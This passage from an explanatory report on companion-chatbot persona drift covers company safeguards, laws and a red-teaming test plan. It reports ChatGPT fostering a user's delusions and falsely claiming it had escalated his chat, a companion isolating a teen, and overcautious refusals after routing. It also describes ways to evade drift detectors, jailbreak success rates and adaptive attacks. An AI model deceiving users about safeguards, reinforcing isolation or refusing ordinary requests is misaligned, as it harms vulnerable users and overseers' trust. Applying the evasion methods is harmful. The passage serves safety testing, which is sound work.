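Character.AI, which hosts companion characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and lower that limit over time. In March 2026, its head of safety engineering told CNN that a dedicated under-18 service prohibits open-ended conversations, according to Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*. The article also describes the 2024 death by suicide of Sewell Setzer III, whose Character.AI companion had told him that his family did not understand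 him. This is the same kind of isolation as in Mara's conversation. If the age check works, an age restriction prevents it for minors without having to detect it, but does not protect adults.

### Routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI's routing is the closest a large public service has come to the safe mode described here. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

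A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they follow safety guidelines more consistently. By late September, OpenAI was testing the router. Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that it decides message by message, that switches are temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked.

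Under this design, a companion's replies can change voice and then change back within a few messages, because Turley's description includes no minimum stay in the safer model. The trigger is a sensitive or emotional topic, not a departure from a persona, so a router like this would probably catch the hint of self-harm at turn 85 but could easily miss turn 70, where the trouble is in Mara's reply.

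Many paying users objected to the routing. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn it off and that it was not very clear when a switch happened. According to The Decoder, neurodivergent users and people under stress described overly cautious answers to neutral statements and more frequent loss of context, which made the tool harder to use for anyone who relied on its stability. These complaints came from people who chose to speak up, so they show what problems can occur but not how common they are.

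OpenAI published its own measurements in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025. It estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines had become 65–80% less frequent across several mental-health areas. The new GPT-5 scored 97% in OpenAI's automatic tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the version released in August. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

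Clinicians who compared replies found smaller but still substantial gains, with 39–52% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. But most of these figures concern the retrained model. OpenAI also rerouted conversations, expanded access to hotlines and added break reminders in the same period. It published no separate estimate for routing, so an operator can't conclude from these figures that switching models works. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has cautioned that AI companies tend to publish results that reflect well on them, according to Santa Clara University's account of the post.

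The post shows how much depends on small error rates. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that rate held for the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026 in *An update on our mental health-related work*, about 1.35 million people would have such conversations each week. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of them.

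ChatGPT no longer makes the most contested switch, from GPT-4o to a more cautious model, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o there on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### Bringing in a person

A human can judge situations that no detector was built for, but few services let a person take over a chat. In August 2025, OpenAI said that trained reviewers looked at conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others, and that they could ban accounts or, if the threat was imminent, contact the police. To protect users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. The parental controls it announced the next month notify parents when the system detects that a teenager is in acute distress.

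OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults, launched on 7 May 2026. A user can nominate a friend, relative or caregiver, whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Because the reviewers check what the automated systems flag, fewer contacts should receive false alarms. The contact gets a message but does not get the conversation, so the chatbot still has to write the next reply. The feature is optional, and someone like Mara's user, who has spent the evening hearing that nobody else understands, may not have nominated anyone.

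Most services therefore rely on the chatbot to persuade the user to seek help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested chatbots in 2,550 conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts declined to seek help ten times and then changed the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended outside help after an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. GPT-5.6 Luna recommended help after an average of 8.17 of the ten and asked about safety in 90.7% of its later replies. Four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing, but rarely recommended outside help.

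Repeating a referral and checking on the user are therefore separate behaviours, and operators choosing a model for safe mode should test both. The test scored only what chatbots wrote, so it is less clear which combination helps people most. A user who has refused a hotline nine times may find the tenth suggestion useless or finally accept it.

### Allan Brooks and the flags nobody acted on

Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began with a question about pi, lasted three weeks in May 2025 and came to more than a million words. Steven Adler, who obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission, describes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) how ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered critical vulnerabilities in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. It urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a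 tractor beam. Brooks had no history of mental illness. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, he broke free of these beliefs with the help of Google's Gemini, which had taken no part in the conversation.

Brooks then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked whether that was true, it insisted that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. ChatGPT had made all of this up, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a chat. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, had found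 the claims so convincing that he began to wonder whether the company had added the feature.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and what it stored about him. When he wrote a second time, he received a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes and a suggestion to mark bad answers with a thumbs-down. He sent a third message with files of excerpts, and again nobody addressed the details.

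A detector could have caught the drift. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released classifiers for studying emotional conversations with ChatGPT, and Adler later ran some of them on parts of the transcripts. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in one sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. At those rates, almost any rule that adds up scores would have raised an alarm within a few turns.

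The percentages would be more informative alongside rates from ordinary chats. If the same classifiers also marked half of ChatGPT's messages in ordinary chats as unwavering agreement, an alarm based on them would be useless. Danilov and colleagues found that Gemma's default Assistant routinely validates users' feelings, so a high score for agreement may be partly normal. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by the team that developed the classifiers, presents their results as statistics about many conversations, not as precise judgements of single ones.

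The transcripts show what ChatGPT wrote, and the published classifiers can score it afterwards, but neither shows what OpenAI's live systems registered in May 2025. Adler told Nolan that the signal from OpenAI's classifiers was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", but Zeff reports that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running safety classifiers on its conversations at the time. Futurism likewise found no statement from OpenAI that it used them. ChatGPT's own claims about flags are no evidence either way. Some live safeguards did exist. Nolan describes a case from April 2025 in which ChatGPT's replies appeared to encourage a distressed man's anger before safety filters eventually activated and urged him to seek help. He died the same day in a confrontation with police.

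Whichever account of OpenAI's systems is right, even a perfect classifier would not have helped Brooks if its output went only to a log. A flag protects a user only if it changes the next reply, closes the chat or reaches a person who can act. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found the same gap between detection and intervention within individual models. Smaller open models, including OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, detected a user's distress about equally well with and without delusional claims in the conversation, but at the most dangerous stage they intervened far less often when the user was delusional. Mara's operator should therefore send a simulated crisis through the live service and check what the user receives.

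ChatGPT's invented escalation also suggests that a chatbot shouldn't describe its own safeguards unless the software supplies the facts. If Mara tells a user at risk that help is coming when nobody has seen the alarm, the user may stop looking for help elsewhere. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its features and testing regularly whether it describes them honestly.

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI said that a court had combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. The claims are unproven, but the litigation may reveal more about which safeguards were running.

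### When the companion suddenly changes

The companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in early 2023, which abruptly changed its characters. Companions that had joined in before now said "let's change the subject". Roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), which treats the update as a natural experiment. Many users felt that their companion had become somebody else, and those who felt this most strongly were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less.

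Replacing GPT-4o brought similar reactions on a larger scale. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote of losing a friend of the heart and crying all morning. Users in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) objected to losing the model without notice or a say in the decision, and some had built their work around it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest more as grief over a lost attachment than as a judgement of the new model's abilities. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

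The protest continued into 2026 under the hashtag Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed the posts and found that the largest group concerned experiences with GPT-4o and trust in the company, with 17,335 posts or 30% of those the researchers could classify. Complaints about routing and about how OpenAI managed the transition formed separate themes. Some users mainly wanted notice and a choice, so an apology or a better replacement model would not have answered every complaint.

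These studies describe a permanent change for everyone, whereas safe mode changes one conversation, perhaps for only a few turns, which could make it easier to bear. But it comes without warning and at the worst moment. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), users of chatbots for mental-health support described refusals as an abrupt withdrawal, in which an attentive voice became impersonal. A mental-health professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI did not want to help. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this abrupt refusal secondary harm, but as a concept paper it explains how such harm might arise and doesn't measure it.

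*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, the user either escalated or left. It recommends pairing a warning with a next step, such as acknowledging the user's point of view. Users interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* preferred refusals that pointed to the system's limits and didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

### Why interrupt at all

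All of this suggests that *W*, the harm of a wrong switch in the decision rule described earlier, is larger for a companion than for most software. It tells us much less about *M*, the harm that a right switch prevents. For Mara's user at turn 85, the switch should be compared with the reply she would otherwise get from a companion that has spent 45 turns cutting her off from her friends. Brooks's three weeks show that waiting can also do harm. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) reports that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, has said that chatbots in long conversations can have difficulty recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory and correcting course. If so, the correction often has to come from outside the conversation.

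A fallback need not be abrupt. *AI Psychosis* (2026) computed a delusion score from the user's latest message and gave it to the model as extra guidance for its reply. Across several model families, this slowed or reversed the growth of delusional language in conversations where it would otherwise have increased. The chat continued with the same model, and the method needed no retraining or access to activations. The result concerns delusional language, so it is only indirect evidence about companion chatbots that isolate lonely users.

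The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Nearly all the complaints are about changes made without notice, in a colder voice and with no way to continue. The case for interrupting requires only a change in what the next reply says. Mara could keep her name and some of her warmth while a fresh model writes her replies from a neutral summary that includes the hint of self-harm. Her first message could explain that the way she responds has been changed out of concern for the user, ask directly whether the user is safe and offer a way to reach a person. The conversation could then continue. No published experiment has compared such a handover with an abrupt one for people at risk, and that comparison would be more useful to an operator than another survey of complaints.

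### What the law requires

California and New York both have laws that require companion chatbots to respond to certain things users say. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, including a notice that refers the user to a crisis service. The companion must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours in a long one. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

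California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for keeping their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

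Neither law requires a drift detector or a safe mode. An operator could meet the central duty by running a classifier on the user's messages and showing a fixed notice with a hotline number. Mara's reply at turn 70 would not trigger the notice, because the user has not yet mentioned self-harm, and a hint at turn 85 might be too vague for a crude classifier to detect. California will collect the number of referrals, but that number also reflects how often the detector raises an alarm, so it can rise because more people are in danger or because the detector has become less accurate.

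In December 2025, China's regulator proposed draft rules for human-like AI services that would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotion or addiction. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave a companion service. The final rules took effect in July 2026 and may differ from the draft, so providers in China have to work from the final text.

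Because the draft addresses dependence, it could justify stepping in before any mention of self-harm, which brings it closer to Mara's case than either American law. But it also requires monitoring every user's feelings much more closely, and a human takeover needs enough trained staff to respond at any hour. Perhaps a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and at that scale even a small false-alarm rate would add heavily to the staff's work.

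## Testing the safeguard against deliberate attack

A safeguard that copes with ordinary drift may fail against someone who is trying to get past it. Mara's user isn't trying to do that, but other people will want Mara to drop her limits. Researchers have tested several parts of the loop under attack, mostly with requests for dangerous or illegal help, so their results apply less directly to a companion that isolates a lonely user.

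### Five kinds of opponent

The result of an attack test depends on what the attacker knows and can do. Five kinds of opponent matter for a persona safeguard.

| Opponent | What they know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| User with a ready-made jailbreak | A prompt that worked for somebody else | Paste it in |
| User who escalates slowly | How the chatbot has replied so far | Choose each message to suit the last reply |
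| User who adapts to the detector | Something about the safeguard, from documentation or trial and error | Try many times and keep whatever raises no alarm |
| User who provokes false alarms | What sets off the alarm | Force the persona into safe mode |
| Holder of the weights | Everything about the model | Edit the model or run it without the safeguard |

No runtime safeguard can stop someone who has the model's weights, because the detector and the cap are separate software that they can leave out when they run the model on their own computer. If Mara is a hosted service that runs on an open-weight model, an attacker can also practise on a private copy, where no alarm reaches the operator, and then use the finished attack on the real service.

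An attacker trying to evade the detector needs to know when it fires, and they can tell from the change in Mara's voice. Telling users about the switch to safe mode makes this clearer, but that is a weak reason to hide the switch, since anyone who has talked with Mara all evening will notice it anyway. Preventing attackers from starting afresh after each failure is more useful. If users can open a new chat or edit an earlier message, the operator should carry the detector's running total over to the new chat or branch.

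An attacker who knows the decision rule can also keep the drift just small enough to avoid triggering it. A cumulative sum with an allowance of 0.5 per turn stays at zero if every turn scores 0.49. Random checks are harder to plan around. If a judge model has a 5% chance of reading the whole conversation after each turn, it has about a 90% chance of doing so at least once during 45 drifted turns.

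### Ready-made persona jailbreaks

*The Assistant Axis* tested ready-made attacks using an existing set of persona jailbreaks. Each jailbreak has a system prompt that assigns the model a malicious character, followed by a question that the character would gladly answer. The test used a sample of 1,100 of these pairs from 44 categories of harm, including hate speech, disinformation and academic cheating. The three models tested gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions without the system prompt, and to 65.3% to 88.5% with it. A judge model scored the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200, which is accurate enough for a difference this large.

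The researchers then pushed the models' activations towards the Assistant by adding a fixed amount of the axis at a middle layer. Harmful answers fell significantly, while refusals rose only slightly in some models. The models usually still discussed the topic but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama played an extremist who was asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

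In a less reassuring published example, Gemma played an activist who encourages self-harm as protest. With steering, its reply no longer called for self-harm, but it still described drastic measures as sometimes necessary before recommending help for anyone struggling. The judge might well pass such a reply because its instructions focus on whether an answer contains enough information to act on, but the same reply from Mara at turn 85 would be a serious failure.

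### How much capping leaves

Activation capping, which holds the projection on the axis above a set minimum, also reduced harmful answers. *The Assistant Axis* reports a reduction of nearly 60%, while Anthropic's post summarising the study, *assistant axis*, reports roughly 50%. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, gives separate rates for the two capped models.

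| Model | Harmful answers without capping | With capping, if the reduction were 60% | With capping, as the article reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 33% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 26% | 33% |

The article's rates amount to reductions of 51% for Qwen and 49% for Llama, so rounding can't explain the gap. Its uncapped rates fall within the paper's range, with Llama's at the bottom, and its reductions match those in Anthropic's own post, so about half is the better estimate. The figure of nearly 60% may come from another of the many settings the researchers tried.

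Even the lower rates of the capped models are far above the 0.5% to 4.5% that the same models show without a jailbreak. If attempts were independent, a user with three such prompts would succeed at least once 79% of the time against the capped Qwen and 70% against the capped Llama. Attempts aren't independent, since a model may resist every prompt in some categories, but a user who collects prompts has a good chance of succeeding.

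These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the cap on the same kind of prompt and nobody adjusted the prompts to get past the cap. An attacker who knew about the cap might try to get harmful answers in the tone of a helpful professional, because capping intervenes only when the model moves away from the Assistant persona.

In another respect, the test may be too harsh for Mara, because the jailbreaks were in the system prompt. Her users can't write to it, and her own instructions would still be in the context during an attack. But the insider-trading jailbreak described earlier was a user message, and it worked on the uncapped Qwen.

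### Defences that meet an unfamiliar attack

A defence can work well against the attacks its builders anticipated but poorly against others. Chen, Wang and colleagues show this in *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) with AlphaSteer, an existing method that learns from examples how to push a model's activations towards refusal. They trained it for Mistral 7B on one family of jailbreaks and tested it on that family and five others. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how harmful and specific they were. The score was 8.8 for the family used in training and averaged 32.3 for the other five.

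Adding two more attack families to the training hardly helped with the remaining three, which still averaged 29.6. When the training covered all six, every score was below 9. A builder who tests a drift detector only on new examples of familiar attacks would miss this weakness. Keeping whole attack families out of training and using them only for testing is safer.

Chen, Wang and colleagues designed their own defence to avoid depending on known jailbreaks. A small network gives each activation a score *f*(*h*), which is high where the model refuses. While the model runs, the defence repeatedly moves the activations in the direction that raises the score fastest:

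*h* ← *h* + *η*∇*f*(*h*),

where *η* is the step size. During training, the network learns to keep the score almost flat around harmless prompts, so that these barely move. It also practises on simulated jailbreaks, which the researchers make by altering the activations directly instead of writing prompts.

An adaptive test then let an attacker optimise its text against the defended Mistral model. The harmfulness score for this kind of attack was 63.3 without the defence and 7.1 with the defence and a fixed attack. It rose to 12.6 when the attacker optimised against the defended model, and to 15.5 when the attacker also looked for places where the defence's own score was flat, which weakened its corrections. The defence still removed about three-quarters of the harm, but the remaining harm was more than twice what the fixed test had shown. The adaptive test covers only one model and one kind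 of attack, and the most informed attacker needs access to the internals of both the model and the defence.

### An attacker trained against the defence

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) used an attacker that learns from experience. Their defence changes the model's weights before release, so it isn't a runtime safeguard.

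The training starts with pairs of requests, one harmful request in plain words and one disguised version of it. The last few tokens before the model begins its reply are the same in both, because they are only formatting. The training minimises

Σ |*h*(disguised) − *h*₀(plain)|²,

summed over those shared tokens and all layers, where *h* is an activation in the model being trained and *h*₀ the corresponding one in the original model. After training, a disguised request should put the model in nearly the same internal state as the plain one, which it would usually refuse. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the same pairs to reproduce the reply they would have given to the plain version.

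The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model, rewarding it for obtaining harmful answers. The attacker then had 40 attempts at each harmful request, and the researchers counted a success if any attempt worked. The table gives success rates for fixed prompts and then for the trained attacker.

| Model | No defence | Trained on replies | Trained on activations |
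|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12%, then 94% | 0%, then 1% | 5%, then 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63%, then 100% | 18%, then 30% | 0%, then 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63%, then 100% | 51%, then 36% | 2%, then 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74%, then 88% | 14%, then 57% | 11%, then 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30%, then 97% | 0%, then 15% | 1%, then 0% |

The undefended gpt-oss-20b looks fairly safe against fixed prompts but fails almost completely against the trained attacker. Much of this difference could come from the number of attempts. If a defence fails 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 40 independent attempts per request will succeed at least once on 33% of requests. If it fails 12% of the time, the attacker will succeed on nearly all requests. Real attackers also get many attempts, so a tester should report the failure rate both per attempt and after a stated number of attempts.

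The trained attacker was sometimes weaker than the fixed prompts. Against Qwen3-1.7B trained on replies, it succeeded on 36% of requests, while the fixed prompts succeeded 51% of the time. A competent human attacker would also try the fixed prompts, so the trained attacker's success rates are closer to a minimum than a worst case. A tester should count the safeguard as broken on a request if either method works.

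The researchers also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page. This matters for a companion that can browse the web or open shared files. For Qwen3-8B trained on replies, fixed injections succeeded 0.4% to 4% of the time, depending on the benchmark. With eight attempts per example, the trained attacker succeeded on 94% of examples, compared with 96% when the model had no defence. The extra attempts alone can't explain the 94% rate, since eight independent attempts with a 4% chance of success each would succeed on only 28% of examples.

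Training on activations did better, but the attacker still succeeded on at least 96% of examples for Gemma and on 37% for gpt-oss-20b, the best result. An operator relying on the fixed test would also have chosen the worse defence for gpt-oss-20b, because training on replies did better against fixed injections. The trained attacker succeeded against that defence on 57% of examples.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with text that had already decided to comply with a harmful request. The models trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on replies often complied. When the replacement also included the first sentence of a harmful answer, Qwen3-8B trained on activations refused in all 82 cases. A safe mode faces a similar problem once Mara has drifted, because the model has to write a good reply after reading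 its own bad ones. The result suggests that training can help, although one passage of bad reasoning is much easier to overcome than 45 turns of a drifted companion.

Training the models against jailbreaks lowered their accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 3 to 8 percentage points. On the two Qwen models, someone with the weights could largely undo the defence by subtracting a single direction from the activations. The researchers did not test the defence against attackers who can use the model's internal calculations to optimise their text, as the attacker did in the Mistral experiment.

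Adaptive attacks don't always succeed much more often than fixed ones. *CounterSteer* (2026) changes activations to protect AI agents from prompt injection. In the paper's test, an attacker repeatedly rewrote its injections against the defended agent. The attack success rate rose only from 0.147 to 0.175, compared with rises of about 0.07 for each of the two strongest rival defences. However, most of the successful attacks had worked without any rewriting, so a fixed test could still find a weakness in the defence.

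These defences protect against harmful requests or hidden instructions. None is a complete drift safeguard, which would monitor a persona, raise an alarm and later restore normal service. Their results show how misleading a fixed test can be, but not how often an attacker would get past Mara's detector.

### Slow escalation

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested defences against attackers who escalate over several turns. The attacker was a language model that chose each message after reading the last reply. The defence is a small add-on whose strength the operator can change while the model runs.

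To build it, they had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents in which an AI follows the principles in Claude's constitution, a written statement of the values Anthropic wants the model to have. Claude also wrote a similar number based on a handbook about careful work that contained no moral principles. They trained one add-on on each set and subtracted the second from the first to remove shared effects such as writing style. The training documents contained no jailbreaks. An earlier attempt that used jailbreaks had worked poorly on unfamiliar ones, much as AlphaSteer did.

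The combined add-on stopped about 30 percentage points more slow-escalation attacks than the undefended model did, and the constitution add-on alone stopped about 15 points more than the undefended model. Instructions in the system prompt helped much less. The main results come from Qwen3.5-4B, and the effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent on three other small models.

System prompts are weak partly because they protect less as the context gets longer. On short single-message attacks, a safety instruction in the system prompt worked about as well as the add-on. When the researchers put long passages from public-domain books between the instruction and the attack, the instruction became less effective, until the model did worse than with no instruction. The add-on kept working because it acts on every token. If Mara's safe mode consists of a new instruction, the operator should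 test it near the end of a long conversation, even if it works perfectly in a short one.

The adjustable strength would also allow a milder safe mode. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest increasing it for a flagged session instead of ending the conversation. Mara could then become more careful as her drift score rose, which might be less upsetting than a sudden change. But even at normal strength, this kind of add-on raised the models' refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made them worse at coding and using tools. The researchers also tested only for harmful requests and general misbehaviour, not for whether a companion kept its character.

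### Provoking false alarms

An attacker may trigger safe mode deliberately to escape the persona's restrictions. This can work if the fallback is the default Assistant and the operator's system prompt disappears with the persona. A tutor that refuses to write essays, for example, might turn into a general assistant that writes them. The operator can prevent this by keeping the persona's restrictions in force during safe mode.

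Other people can cause false alarms too. Someone might plant text in a shared document or web page to make the companion switch to safe mode when it reads the text. In a group chat, one member could trigger safe mode and the others would lose the companion's usual persona. An operator who receives many false alarms may raise the threshold, which makes real drift harder to detect.

Attackers can also weaken a detector through feedback buttons. In Compass, the detector for coding agents, five dishonest reports that an alarm was wrong would cut the weight of the sentence that triggered the alarm to 17% of its original value. If Mara's detector learned from feedback this way, her operator should limit how much one user can change it and keep those changes from affecting other users.

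The available evidence on provoked alarms is indirect. With the defence that Chen, Wang and colleagues built, Mistral refused 20.7% of borderline but harmless questions, up from 1.7%, and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 23.3%, up from 4.6%. If refusals were independent, asking the defended Mistral three such questions would produce at least one refusal about half the time. Someone trying to provoke a refusal could succeed more often by reusing questions that had worked.

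### A test plan for the whole loop

Testing the detector and the reversion separately can make a weak safeguard look good. Suppose an attacker can lead an unprotected Mara into harm in all 200 test conversations. With the safeguard, the alarm comes before the first harmful reply in 150 of them (75%). The next reply is safe in 135 of those 150 (90%), and in 108 of those 135 (80%), Mara doesn't relapse in the next 20 turns. Only 108 of the 200 conversations (54%) stay free of harm, even though each separate rate is at least 75%.

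A full test should therefore run complete conversations with simulated users, including attackers, ordinary users and people in distress whom Mara supports well. When the alarm goes off, the tester copies the conversation, as in the comparison of reversions proposed earlier. One copy continues with the real reversion, one with a placebo and one with no change. The judges should again not know which copy they are reading. The test needs seven measurements.

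1. Harm before the alarm: count the harmful replies that the user has already read, according to a definition written before the test. Count isolating the user separately from encouraging self-harm.
2. Delay: count the turns between the point where human readers first see Mara leave her persona and the alarm. Then count any further turns before her replies change.
3. Success of the reversion: judge whether the next reply is safe and helpful, not whether the detector's score recovers.
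4. Relapse: record whether and when Mara drifts again over at least 20 more turns of pressure from the simulated user.
5. False reversions: report the share of harmless conversations that the safeguard interrupts, with a separate figure for distressed users. Also measure how many messages someone needs to trigger safe mode on purpose.
6. Placebo reversion: insert text of the same length and format but with unrelated content. If the real reversion hands the conversation to another model, the placebo can hand it to a fresh copy of the same one.
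7. An informed attacker: tell the attacker which baseline, detector, decision rule and safe mode the system uses, and allow many attempts.

The placebo shows how much of the benefit comes from the content of the reversion. If 80 of the 200 conversations stay free of harm with the placebo, the content accounts for only 28 of the 108 successes. With separate groups of 200 conversations, the 95% interval for that 14-percentage-point difference would run from about 4 to 24 points, so a much smaller test would often fail to detect it.

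The tester also needs the unmodified copy, because a placebo can itself help or harm the model. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, placebo exchanges improved the manner of drifted models. But models became easier to jailbreak when Lowet and Kurzeja used the placebo add-on, which was trained only on the handbook about careful work.

*MASCing* (2026), a paper on steering how a model routes text through its specialised parts, offers a useful design for testing against an informed attacker. The attacker is told that the target uses a fixed form of steering and asked to look for approaches that the steering doesn't cover. The attacker gets up to ten rounds and five separate trials for each of 100 harmful aims, with the same number of attempts against the defended and undefended models. One model acts as a judge during the test and tells the attacker whether it has succeeded. A different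 judge decides the final result, so the attacker can't win merely by exploiting the first judge's errors.

In tests on Mara, the attacker should also try to get her to isolate the user, which standard sets of harmful requests don't cover. Attackers needn't be malicious. A lonely user who wants the old Mara back may search just as persistently for words that restore her, and share them with other users.

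The final judge should score harm and broken text separately. A strong change to the activations can make a model produce nonsense, which a simple test would count as harmless. The judge in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) gives each reply one score from 0 to 3 for harm and another for broken or repetitive text. If the Assistant's position varies with language, as the title states, a minimum chosen for English may be wrong for Spanish. The operator should repeat the test in every language Mara speaks.

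### Which parts researchers have tested

Several studies have already tried parts of this plan.

| Part of the plan | Closest test | What is missing for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the alarm, and delay | Yan and colleagues, on jailbreaks over several turns | No reversion after the alarm |
| Success of the reversion | *The Assistant Axis*, with fixed prompts and replayed conversations | Capping was on from the start |
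| Relapse | Ding and colleagues, over about 100 messages | Coding sessions in which no user resisted the change |
| False reversions | Yan and colleagues, on harmless conversations | A count of alarms, with no distressed companion users |
| Placebo | Ding and colleagues | No attacker |
| Informed attacker | Chen, Wang and colleagues and *MASCing* | No persona, and no return to normal service |

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* comes closest to connecting the steps, because it used a baseline, a drift score, an alarm and a correction for its simulated students, and the researchers tracked what happened afterwards. But it had no attacker and no harmful behaviour to prevent. None of these studies carried out all seven measurements on one system.

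The basic test would need only modest computing. Three groups of 200 conversations, each lasting 105 turns, would require 63,000 replies from Mara, about a fifth of the number needed to build the Assistant Axis for one model. Training an attacker would take more computing, but the largest expense would probably be paying clinicians to read the conversations.
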